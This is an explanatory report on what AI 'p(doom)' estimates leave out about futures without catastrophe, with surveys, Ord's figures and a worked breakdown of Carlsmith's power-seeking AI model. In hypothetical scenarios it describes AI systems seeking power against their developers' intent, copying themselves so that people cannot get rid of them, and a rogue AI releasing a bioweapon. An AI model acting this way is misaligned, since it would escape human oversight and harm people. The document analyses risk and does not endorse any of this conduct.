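# What AI doom probabilities leave out about the futures without catastrophe

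## What a doom probability says and what it leaves out

A doom probability, or p(doom), is one person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Some published figures cover catastrophes from every cause, including AI. AI researchers shared such numbers for years before most people had heard of them. They became widely known in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Other people's estimates vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 10%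 to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

If the probability of doom is 10%, the other 90%, the remainder, covers every future without a catastrophe, whether or not things turn out fine. People who hear "10%" usually conclude that there is a 90% chance of things turning out fine. But the remainder is defined only by what it excludes, so we can't infer from its size how good the futures in it would be. Similarly, a surgeon who puts the risk of dying in an operation at 10% hasn't told the patient how many survivors will walk again.

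Some people who give a doom probability also predict what happens if doom is avoided. Asked for his number, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. Taken literally, those figures leave no probability for a future that is just all right. He was speaking on a conference stage and had just said that he hated the term, so it would be unfair to treat his answer as a considered forecast. Still, the 75% is a second prediction, and it needs its own evidence. The near-utopia reading of a doom probability treats the whole remainder as a very good future. Fortune (2026) describes Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, as wary of exact odds of humanity's downfall and equally sceptical of a paradise without scarcity.

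The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about planners at a big maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about what form the computers would take. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would not have prepared them for laptops and game consoles. A doom probability could likewise be exactly right and still not describe the futures without catastrophe.

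### Extinction, takeover and disempowerment

Existential catastrophe is the broadest of the events that people call doom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential," a definition quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts these catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world in which civilization has collapsed and never recovers, or a world in which civilization is intact but stuck in a terrible form.

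The simplest case is extinction, for example if an AI system, or a person using one, released an engineered disease that killed everyone. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction counts as a catastrophe. It also wouldn't be a disaster in itself if humans slowly evolved into another species with minds like ours.

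An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world, whether or not people survive. For example, the systems that run factories, networks and armies might stop taking instructions, with nobody able to make them obey. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes an existential catastrophe without extinction, in which an AI creates a nearly worthless future but keeps *Homo sapiens* going, much as people conserve giant pandas. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, also separates loss of control from mass death in a remark quoted by Axios. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, but says only that most people "could" die if that happens.

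Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives but loses control over its future for good. This can follow from a takeover, or governments and companies might hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide better and faster, until people could no longer take back control. Later generations might live comfortably but have no say in anything important. People disagree about whether this would destroy humanity's potential. The outcome may seem tolerable to someone who cares mostly about how people's lives go, but an almost total loss to someone who cares about what humanity could have achieved over thousands of years.

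These events overlap but are not the same. Greaves notes that even a takeover that ended in human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe, if the AI went on to create great numbers of other beings with good lives. So what the remainder includes depends on which event the speaker had in mind. Hubinger's figure is about AI killing everyone. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, likewise reserves the term "x-risk" for extinction by AI. Subtracting such a figure from 100% leaves a remainder that still includes every future in which people survive but are disempowered by AI and, if the figure has a deadline, futures in which extinction comes later. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal survey on a web forum, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but it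 is enough to show that the narrow usage isn't rare.

### Three worlds in the remainder

Suppose someone estimates a 10% chance of existential catastrophe of any kind. The remaining 90% still includes very different futures.

One is a flourishing world, which is secure and far better than today's for nearly everyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes one version, which it calls common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere as they choose, and they are extremely happy. They can do nearly anything that harms no one else. Bargaining has replaced war, the natural world has recovered, and animals suffer very little. A flourishing world could be much more modest. A girl born in a poor district of Lagos might expect a century of good health and work only at what interests her, in a world where no government or gang could start a nuclear war or a plague.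 Security matters as much as wealth, so a rich world that could destroy itself at any time would not qualify.

Another future without catastrophe is a mediocre world, somewhat better than today or much like it. Doctors cure most cancers. Software does most office work, and average incomes are higher, though rents have risen too. Thousands of nuclear warheads are still on missiles, a new pandemic arrives every few decades, and parliaments still argue about pensions. People living there would probably not think of themselves as survivors, and they would have most of our problems.

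A troubled world is worse than today for many people, though humanity's long-term prospects remain open. In such a world, police forces in a third of countries might use AI to read every message, and opponents of the government might disappear. A disease from a badly run laboratory might have killed hundreds of millions, and rival blocs might fight repeated wars with automated weapons. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026) fears something close to this in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about some people using it to oppress and kill others. A reader who saw only his view on extinction could easily take him for an optimist.

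Disasters in a troubled world can be enormous. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses of various sizes, up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of a disaster of roughly that size below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. It would kill several times as many people as both world wars, but if the survivors rebuilt, someone who gave a 10% chance of existential doom would count it in the "safe" 90%.

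Whether a troubled world counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on something that nobody alive at the time could know. Greaves gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses AI to take over the world and looks certain to last. If the definition depends on how much value the future actually loses, and the regime falls after thirty years, then its takeover was not an existential catastrophe.

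### The same 10%, a different 90%

Comparing two people's views of the futures without catastrophe requires conditional probability. The probability of A given B is the chance of A counting only the cases in which B holds, or P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). If someone gives a flourishing world a 72% chance and existential catastrophe a 10% chance, their probability of a flourishing world given no catastrophe is 72/90, or 80%.

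Now take two imaginary forecasters, Ada and Boris, with invented numbers.

| Outcome | Ada | Ada, given no catastrophe | Boris | Boris, given no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 10% | – | 10% | – |
| Flourishing world | 72% | 80% | 9% | 10% |
| Mediocre world | 9% | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| Troubled world | 9% | 10% | 36% | 40% |

A survey that asked only for p(doom) would record the same answer from Ada and Boris, even though Ada expects something wonderful and Boris thinks a troubled world is four times as likely as a flourishing one. You can't even tell from p(doom) which forecaster is more hopeful. Suppose a third forecaster, Clara, gives catastrophe 20% and a flourishing world the other 80%. Her p(doom) is twice Boris's, although she gives a flourishing world nearly nine times the probability he does.

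The extra numbers, even if rough, at least give people something to argue with, but there is a fair objection to asking for them. Hinton told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", a remark that Scribner quotes, and splitting one gut feeling into four doesn't make it better informed. However, a reader who assumes the remainder is a good future has already made such a split, with 90% on flourishing and nothing on the other two worlds. That forecast is far bolder than Ada's, and nobody had to defend it.

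### Who needs the missing split

People deciding whether to build much more capable AI have the most obvious need for a breakdown of the futures without doom. Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, and argues for pausing development now. He claims no precision for the figure. If the risk is that high, the breakdown of the other half may not change many minds, but it could if the risk is 10%. Someone willing to run a 10% risk for Ada's 72% chance of a flourishing world might well refuse the same risk for Boris's 9%, particularly if waiting a few years would improve the odds. A person with a fixed ceiling on acceptable risk, however, can decide from the doom figure alone. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, the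 median respondent found a doom probability of 1% already too high for developing human-level AI, though only a handful of people answered.

The split also matters to people choosing which risks to work on. Gowers writes that until recently climate change was his "anxiety of choice", and that he had thought much less about extinction by AI. He also gives the usual argument for taking the AI risk seriously, which is that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure depends only on the change in risk and the size of the world's population, so it can't settle the comparison with climate change, whose likely damage is mostly to futures that people do live to see. Counting only existential catastrophes would give little weight to work on the climate, and not much more to Franzen's worry about oppression.

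Even for someone who works only on preventing catastrophe, the remainder affects what success is worth. Suppose a project lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that point divides in the same way as the rest of the remainder. The project adds 0.8 points to the chance of a flourishing world by Ada's numbers, but only 0.1 by Boris's. By his numbers it also adds 0.4 points to the chance of a troubled world, so he might reasonably ask whether he could do more good by improving the futures in which people survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests some ways to do this, such as spreading power among the institutions that will govern advanced AI, or postponing decisions that could not be undone.

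In a passage that the same essay quotes, Bostrom himself wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when the likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. If the scenarios do divide that way, Boris is badly mistaken and the subtraction does little harm. Some people argue that civilizations which survive will tend towards something near the best possible.

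The rest of this report first covers which event a published figure refers to, the other branches of risk models such as Joseph Carlsmith's, the choice of categories for futures without catastrophe, and how people answer when asked about the whole range of outcomes. It then covers the case for and against expecting a near-best future, a full distribution and ways to check it, the use of that distribution in decisions about building superintelligence and choosing among risks, and the questions that remain open.

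## Finding out which event a published figure counts

Two people can publish the same doom probability but mean different things by it. One may mean that AI kills everyone by 2035, and the other that humanity never achieves what it could have, from any cause and with no deadline. To work out which futures the remaining probability includes, a reader has to find the original question and check the event, the deadline, any condition on the estimate, and the causes it covers. Changing any of these can move a whole class of futures into or out of the remainder.

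### The event

In the spring and summer of 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security specialists, most of them current or former US officials. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the respondents' answers about three different events. The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. Only 26% gave a probability of 10% or more to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of AI-driven extinction in the next 50 years below 1%.

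The respondents may worry about AI more than their colleagues do, since the Institute recruited them through professional networks. But that can't explain the gaps between the three sets of answers, which come from largely the same people. The deadlines can't explain the gaps either, because the event with the highest estimate has the shortest deadline. Subtracting the extinction figure from 100% leaves over 99%, and by these specialists' own estimates, a large part of that remainder consists of futures in which people have lost control of AI.

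A threshold of 10 million deaths causes the opposite problem, because it counts disasters from which humanity would recover. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says that Covid may have killed more than 25 million people but was not an existential risk. An AI-caused disaster half as deadly would still count as a catastrophe in the survey. Subtracting the survey's probability of catastrophe from 100% therefore leaves out many troubled worlds, and perhaps some mediocre ones.

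The Institute for Security and Technology misstated a result of its own survey on the web page for *AI and the Future of National Security*. The page gives 33% as the share of respondents who expect loss of control within ten years, but 33% is the median probability they gave for it.

Catastrophe becomes the likely outcome if its definition includes less severe harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) thought AI would more likely than not drive a major harmful event by 2050. But the median superforecaster gave a 0.88% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by then.

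Other questions are about lost value, which can include futures in which nothing terrible happens. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He first asked how likely it was that the future's value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical safety research. His second question was the same, except that the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The 44 people who replied gave a median answer of 20% and a mean of about 30% to the first question, and a median of 30% and a mean of about 40% to the second.

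A future in which everyone alive in 2200 is healthy, free and rich would be flourishing by today's standards. It may still be worth drastically less than what was possible if humanity never settles the thousands of galaxies it could have filled with equally good lives. One respondent to Bensinger's survey couldn't tell whether the question covered a great future like this or only a ruined one, and gave 20% as a compromise. Another gave 50% for AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted, on a reading that included futures in which people never develop AI advanced enough to reach the best outcomes, but said the answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading. The second respondent's beliefs therefore supported two figures 35 points apart, and many of the futures that make up the difference could be perfectly ordinary.

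Bensinger meant a large relative loss. He left its size open because he didn't want people to get stuck on the threshold when many AI disasters would destroy nearly all of the future's value, though he later said a number would have been useful. He would call the loss of 10% of all reachable galaxies an existential catastrophe. Ord also leaves the threshold vague, but writes that very little of humanity's potential remains after an existential catastrophe. A future worth 60% of the best one would therefore be an existential catastrophe by Bensinger's standard but not by Ord's.

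### The deadline

Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* covers a century. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020) reports it as a roughly 1 in 6 risk that humanity won't make it through. The estimate counts permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. Readers can easily miss this in retellings such as 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, which introduces the figure as a 1 in 6 chance of our future "being extinguished this century".

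Subtracting 1 in 6 from 100% leaves about 83%. But on page 169 of the book, Ord also guesses that humanity has about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential, by which he means something close to the best future open to it. *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, an essay about futures that are neither catastrophic nor close to the best, shows how the two numbers fit together. Ord thinks this century holds about a third of all existential risk, so the total is about 3 × 1/6, or one half.

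| Outcome | Ord's implied probability |
|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe within a century | about 17% |
| Existential catastrophe later | about 33% |
| Humanity fulfils its potential | about 50% |
| Anything else | about 0% |

The 83% chance of getting through the century therefore includes a 33% chance of a later catastrophe. Even if humanity gets through the century, its chance of fulfilling its potential is 50/83, or about 60%. Someone who quotes Ord for a five in six chance of a wonderful future overstates his estimate by 33 percentage points.

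The zero in the last row is harder to interpret. According to the same essay, either Ord thinks that mediocre futures have a negligible chance of lasting, or he counts them as existential catastrophes because humanity never fulfils its potential in them. The essay also notes a problem with this broader definition, which is that a disappointing future consists of something good never happening, so it has no date and can't occur "within a century". It suggests that under this definition disappointing futures could account for at most all of the existential risk after this century, or 33% of the total probability. On the other reading, they would get almost none.

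Ord's estimates are too rough for the zero to be treated as a forecast. He introduced the one-in-two figure with "If forced to guess", and he warned that each of his estimates for individual risks could easily be three times too high or too low. A much smaller error would leave room for plenty of mediocre futures. His remark is also about what humanity *eventually* achieves. Readers can learn very little from it about their grandchildren's lives, because it is compatible with a mediocre or even troubled world in 2100, provided that things go well later.

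Ord's later statements don't resolve the question. In the 2024 talk he repeated 1 in 10 for AI and said that none of his rounded numbers had moved that far, but he did not revisit the one-in-two figure. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, an interview published in November 2025, he called the risk from AI "certainly less speculative now" and thought it plausible both that AI would lead to catastrophe and that it wouldn't.

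Deadlines matter even over shorter periods. In another 2021 survey, 75 people who worked on AI risk gave a median probability of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, and 5% for one within the next 50 years. For a respondent who gave both answers, the 95% left over from the 50-year figure would include 5 points for catastrophes that happen later. Joseph Carlsmith's much-quoted estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI also covers only the period up to 2070.

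### The condition

Some estimates apply only if something else happens first, usually the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or outperforms people at almost every task. Ord puts the chance that AGI will arrive this century at very roughly one in two. His 1 in 10 estimate for AI has no such condition. If AGI arrives this century, his estimate is 1 in 5, because 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. Both numbers express the same view, but a headline using the conditional one could make him sound twice as worried.

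Conditioning on AGI also changes which futures make up the remainder. Suppose that only AGI could cause an AI catastrophe. The unconditional remainder of 90% then consists of 50 points in which nobody builds AGI this century and 40 points in which somebody builds it without an AI catastrophe. At most those 40 points can be futures in which superhuman AI has cured every disease and made everyone rich. After conditioning, every future in the remaining 80% contains AGI, although those futures could still be mediocre or troubled.

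Conditions about human effort are easier to overlook. One AI safety researcher estimated a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe if longtermists, people who put great weight on the far future, did nothing about it. He added that if their work halved the risk, his unconditional estimate would be 1 in 20. A reader who saw only the 1 in 10 figure would miss the futures in which that work succeeds.

In the notes to his question about safety research, Bensinger asked respondents to compare the actual future with one in which humanity made a huge effort on safety, for example by having ten thousand top researchers work on it for 200 subjective years as computer emulations. One respondent reasoned that so large an effort might also fix coordination failures, possibly including nuclear war and climate change. Such an answer partly reflects how much good the research effort could do, so it can't serve as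 a plain forecast of AI catastrophe.

### The causes

Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10 from "unaligned artificial intelligence" and 1 in 6 from all causes. Subtracting only the AI figure leaves 90%, but by his numbers about 7 points of that are existential catastrophes from other causes, including pandemics, which he puts at 1 in 30. People often compare one person's AI estimate with another's total as if both were estimates of the same event.

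Even an estimate for AI alone can be unclear about what AI has to do. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* distinguishes five possibilities:

- An AI system doesn't try to follow the instructions or values of its operators.
- It does try, but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- It faithfully serves operators whose aims are terrible for everyone else.
- It gives humanity what people believe they value, but not what they would value after reflection.
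- Systems with no goals of their own have dangerous side effects, such as upsetting the balance between nuclear powers.

Ord writes mostly about an AI system seizing control. He also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future, but it isn't clear whether his 1 in 10 includes them. His table puts dystopias in a different row, "other anthropogenic risks", at 1 in 50, together with threats such as nanotechnology and aliens. It's hard to say which row would cover a government that used obedient AI to rule forever. The ambiguity matters because, as Scribner explains, experts worry about people turning powerful AI into a weapon as well as losing control of it. If an estimate covers only misalignment, the remaining probability includes futures in which people use AI as a weapon.

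A wider set of causes should produce a higher estimate, but differences between respondents can hide the effect. The other 2021 survey included misuse of AI and got a mean of 23%. Bensinger asked more narrowly about AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted, and got about 40%. The gap is probably partly due to who replied. Five of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey, and the median answer from MIRI was 70%. The other survey also offered fourteen possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

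### Alive but not in charge

The hardest cases are futures in which people, or beings much like them, survive but are not in charge. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

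Respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One would not count a future in which human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another took disempowerment to mean that humanity loses control and few or none of its values survive, which would exclude a deliberate handover to a successor species that kept many of them. A third put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future need not be bad. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their time even now. Averaging these answers mixes estimates of different events, so readers can't tell from the 25% how many of the futures it covers would be bad to live in.

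A published figure can depend heavily on whether the question's wording covers an AI takeover with survivors. Commenting on the Summit results, one AI safety researcher put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague who thought a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of a takeover that ends in extinction and a 26% chance of one that doesn't. A survey about extinction would include those 26 points in the remainder, even though the colleague also expected about half of all living people to die, on average, after a takeover.

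AI successors raise a different problem. Nearly any definition of doom would include a future in which everyone died and mindless machines took over the Earth. But suppose humans gradually handed the world over to conscious AI systems that loved music, cared about one another and shared most human values. If no humans were left, a literal count of extinctions would include this future. Someone who thinks humanity's successors could fulfil its potential might consider it a success. Others would see it as a terrible loss however happy the successors were, and rewording the question will not resolve that disagreement about values.

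The Summit question doesn't settle whether a stable dictatorship counts as "human disempowerment". If a small group used AI to rule everyone else forever, most people would have lost all power, but humans would still be in charge. This is a large gap, because 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the field to put more resources into preventing takeovers by people using AI. They evidently took the danger seriously, but readers can't tell whether their 25% includes it.

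The table below sets these cases against the definitions used so far, leaving aside deadlines and causes.

| Future | Extinction | Ord's existential catastrophe | Value "drastically less" | Summit question | 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless dictatorship backed by AI | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Only if it kills that many |
| No humans, but AI successors with human values | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Respondents disagreed | Depends how humans die out |
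| AI takeover, people live on in comfort | No | If little potential remains | Probably | Yes, on most readings | No |
| People in charge, comfortable, far below their potential | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No |

Some critics also objected to who was invited to the Summit. One argued that most invitees agreed with a particular group of organisations, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk. He also complained that the reading list promoted memos about takeover by people using AI before respondents answered questions about priorities. An organiser accepted that the group was selective but thought that many attendees had filled in the survey before reading much. Another critic would have preferred to hear from a few original thinkers in each camp, including the strongest opponents of the majority view. These objections are good reasons not to treat 25%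 as the opinion of experts in general. The selection may also have affected how respondents read the question, since a different group might have been much less relaxed about being replaced by AI successors.

### Whether to drop "p(doom)"

The term has so many meanings that some people want to stop using it. Their main argument is that it puts the death of everyone in the same category as a future in which everybody has a very good life but humanity misses 99.99% of the value it could have created. The second future is a disaster only on some moral views, chiefly total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. If you think failing to create happy people is nothing like killing them, you may care much more about preventing a permanent dictatorship than about settling distant galaxies. The two futures may also need different remedies. Another problem is that "the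 probability of doom" can suggest the chance that catastrophe is already inevitable, when most people mean the chance that it will happen.

Defenders of the term answer that many useful words have several meanings, and that speakers only need to explain which one they intend. That works in conversation, where someone can ask, but people tend to leave out the definition when they repeat a published number. The term is harmless as a name for the general subject, but anyone publishing an estimate would do better to write "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100", or to give separate figures for separate outcomes, as Paul Christiano has done.

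Before subtracting a published figure from 100%, it is worth checking the following:

- Which event does it count? Test the wording on a permanent dictatorship, a takeover with survivors, AI successors, and a pleasant future far below humanity's potential. If you can't place one of them, work out the remainder both with it and without it.
- By when? Catastrophes after the deadline are still in the remainder.
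- On what condition? To get the overall probability, multiply the estimate by the probability of the condition, then add any risk that exists when the condition fails.
- From which causes? If the figure covers only AI, or only misaligned AI, the remainder still contains the other catastrophes.
- Who answered, and is the number a median probability, a mean, or the share of people who gave a certain answer?

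## What the other branches of a decomposed risk model contain

Some forecasters publish the steps behind a doom probability. They break the path to catastrophe into stages, estimate how likely each stage is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls such models "conjunctive" because every condition must hold for the catastrophe to occur. In every future without the catastrophe, the path stops at some stage, so a reader can use the same estimates to calculate how likely it is to stop at each one.

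The best-known model of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. It starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI system that makes plans would have a reason to gain power and keep it. If the system's goals were wrong and people lost control of it, humanity could end up permanently powerless.

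### Six premises and six exits

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. The last column of the table gives the chance that the premise in that row is the first to fail.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Chance of leaving the chain here |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced agents: AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion | 65% | 35% |
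| There are strong incentives to build advanced agents | 80% | 13% |
| Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 31.2% |
| Some deployed agents do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 7.3% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 8.1% |
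| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. The last column shows the chance of leaving the chain at each premise, which Carlsmith doesn't calculate. It is the probability that all the earlier premises hold, multiplied by the chance that this one fails. For example, the two premises before the one about alignment both hold with a probability of 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, and the alignment premise then fails 60% of the time, so the exit has a probability of 0.52 × 0.60 = 31.2%. The six exits add up to 94.9%. An appendix lists each premise's chance of failing if the earlier ones hold (35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%), but you can't add those figures because each applies to a smaller set of futures than the one before.

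The decimals are only there to make the rows add up. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. For instance, someone might build dangerous agents out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. The other branches therefore include a small chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI.

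### What the world is like at each exit

Carlsmith's estimates leave a 35% chance that nobody can affordably build advanced agents by 2070. This could be a peaceful world in which the research proved harder than expected. But Carlsmith predicts that people will eventually be able to build such systems unless a catastrophe or something else disrupts scientific progress. A nuclear war in 2040 that destroyed the world's chip factories would also put the world in this branch, and decades of economic stagnation might too. The danger may also just come later, since he says his estimate would be higher with a later deadline.

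The 13% branch covers worlds in which people could build advanced agents but have no strong reason to. They instead use separate specialised programs, with no plans of their own, to read medical scans, design proteins and route lorries. Such a world could be very rich, but it could also have very effective secret police, because software can recognise faces and read messages without understanding power.

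The branch in which alignment is not much harder has a probability of 31.2%. In these worlds, training may remove most of the tendency to seek power, or badly behaved agents may give themselves away in tests so that nobody wants to deploy them. But "aligned" here means only that an agent doesn't seek power in ways its designers didn't intend, so agents that faithfully obey a dictator count as aligned. Carlsmith deliberately leaves out scenarios in which AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways", so some of these worlds could be permanent dictatorships, which are existential catastrophes by Ord's definition. Carlsmith also thinks that sophisticated AI systems may deserve moral concern and that careless ways of training and containing them could do serious harm. If so, a world with billions of well-behaved but miserable AI workers would also belong to this branch.

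In another 7.3% of cases alignment is hard but power-seeking agents never do $1 trillion of damage. People might have taken early accidents seriously, or the agents might not have been capable enough to do more. By Carlsmith's figures Chernobyl cost about $770 billion, so a single AI failure that expensive wouldn't reach the threshold on its own. Governments might also have avoided large failures by abandoning AI agents after a bad scare, along with the medicines and cheap energy the agents might have produced. There is a precedent in nuclear power, which countries such as the US cut back after accidents. Carlsmith thinks this plausibly did more harm than good.

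The 8.1% exit covers the widest range of futures. At the mild end, misaligned agents do $1 trillion of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, before people get them under control. At the other end, people only just escape permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith described a world in between when replying to a review by Nate Soares of MIRI, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021). A rogue AI system crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before the rest of the world stops it by turning off the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He could imagine countries then banning the research and threatening to bomb one another's computing clusters. All of this would fall in the 95% outside his headline figure.

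The same branch includes futures in which people share power with misaligned agents that they can't get rid of, perhaps because the agents have made too many copies of themselves. Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be dire by then and doubts that it would be stable, since agents with long-term goals would keep trying to gain more power. If they took full control in 2075, that would fall outside the period the model covers.

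That leaves 0.3% for futures in which humanity permanently loses power but the loss isn't a catastrophe. The agents in charge might be happy, conscious beings, or share enough human values to create a good future. Carlsmith admits he hadn't thought much about this premise.

None of the six premises is about war between countries, engineered pandemics or the distribution of wealth. Any of the other branches could lead to a world with free elections and falling poverty, or to one with neither. The 94.9% can also include existential catastrophes with other causes, as did the probability left over from Ord's estimate for AI.

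### After the first two premises come true

Companies now build and sell AI agents that make plans and outperform the best humans at some of the tasks on Carlsmith's list. If we treat the first two premises as certain for that reason and keep the 2021 probabilities for the other four, the chance of catastrophe becomes 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%.

| Outcome by 2070 | 2021 estimate | Share of the 2021 remainder | First two premises certain | Share of the new remainder |
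|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced agents | 35% | 36.9% | 0% | 0% |
| No strong incentive to build them | 13% | 13.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Alignment not much harder | 31.2% | 32.9% | 60% | 66.6% |
| No trillion-dollar failure | 7.3% | 7.7% | 14% | 15.5% |
| Costly failures, no permanent disempowerment | 8.1% | 8.6% | 15.6% | 17.3% |
| Disempowerment, no catastrophe | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Existential catastrophe | 5.1% | – | 9.9% | – |

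The premise that alignment is difficult still has a probability of 40%, and the probabilities of the later premises haven't changed either. But half of the 2021 remainder consisted of worlds without advanced agents, many of which might have been much like our own. Ruling those worlds out almost doubles the probability of every later outcome, because each is divided by 0.52, the old probability that the first two premises would both hold. The chance that alignment turns out to be manageable rises from 31.2% to 60%, and the chance that power-seeking agents cause at least $1 trillion of damage, with or without a later catastrophe, rises from 13.5% to 26%.

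*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) illustrates the same effect with an example from Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there's an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there's a 10% chance that it's big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there were no waterfall, you would expect to see a sign a mile downstream, but when you get there you don't see one. Your risk of dying rises to 10%, even though you've learned nothing about the size of the waterfall. The chances of the other outcomes change much more. The chance of calm water falls from 20% to zero, and the chance of a drop you would survive rises from 72% to 90%.

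Questions that the model leaves out can also become more important as advanced agents become more likely. As an invented example, one in ten of the worlds in which alignment is not much harder might end up under a permanent dictatorship that uses obedient AI. That would add 3.1 percentage points to the probability of dictatorship under the 2021 estimates, but 6 points once advanced agents are certain.

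The 9.9% is close to Carlsmith's own revised estimate, but he reached his differently. In May 2022 he added a note to the report putting his estimate above 10%. *Predictable updating about AI risk* explains that he realised soon after publishing the report that his original 5% was too low. Combined with a 65% chance of advanced agents, 5% implied that he would be about 92% confident of avoiding existential catastrophe if he saw such agents being built (1 − 0.05/0.65 = 0.92), and he expected to be much more frightened than that.

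The note has no new numbers for the individual premises, so we can't work out the new remainder from it. Doubling either the 40% for the difficulty of alignment or the 40% for permanent disempowerment would have raised Carlsmith's overall estimate to 10.3%. But the chance of costly failures that stop short of permanent disempowerment would be about 16% in the first case and under 3% in the second. In his replies to Soares, he did say he was thinking about revising the disempowerment premise, because trillion-dollar failures and complete loss of control might go together more often than he had assumed.

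Setting two premises to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged is only an exercise. Some people will doubt that today's agents have all the properties in Carlsmith's definition. Someone who gives the first two premises a joint probability of 90% and keeps the other probabilities the same should put catastrophe at 8.9% and still give 10% to worlds without advanced agents or much reason to build them.

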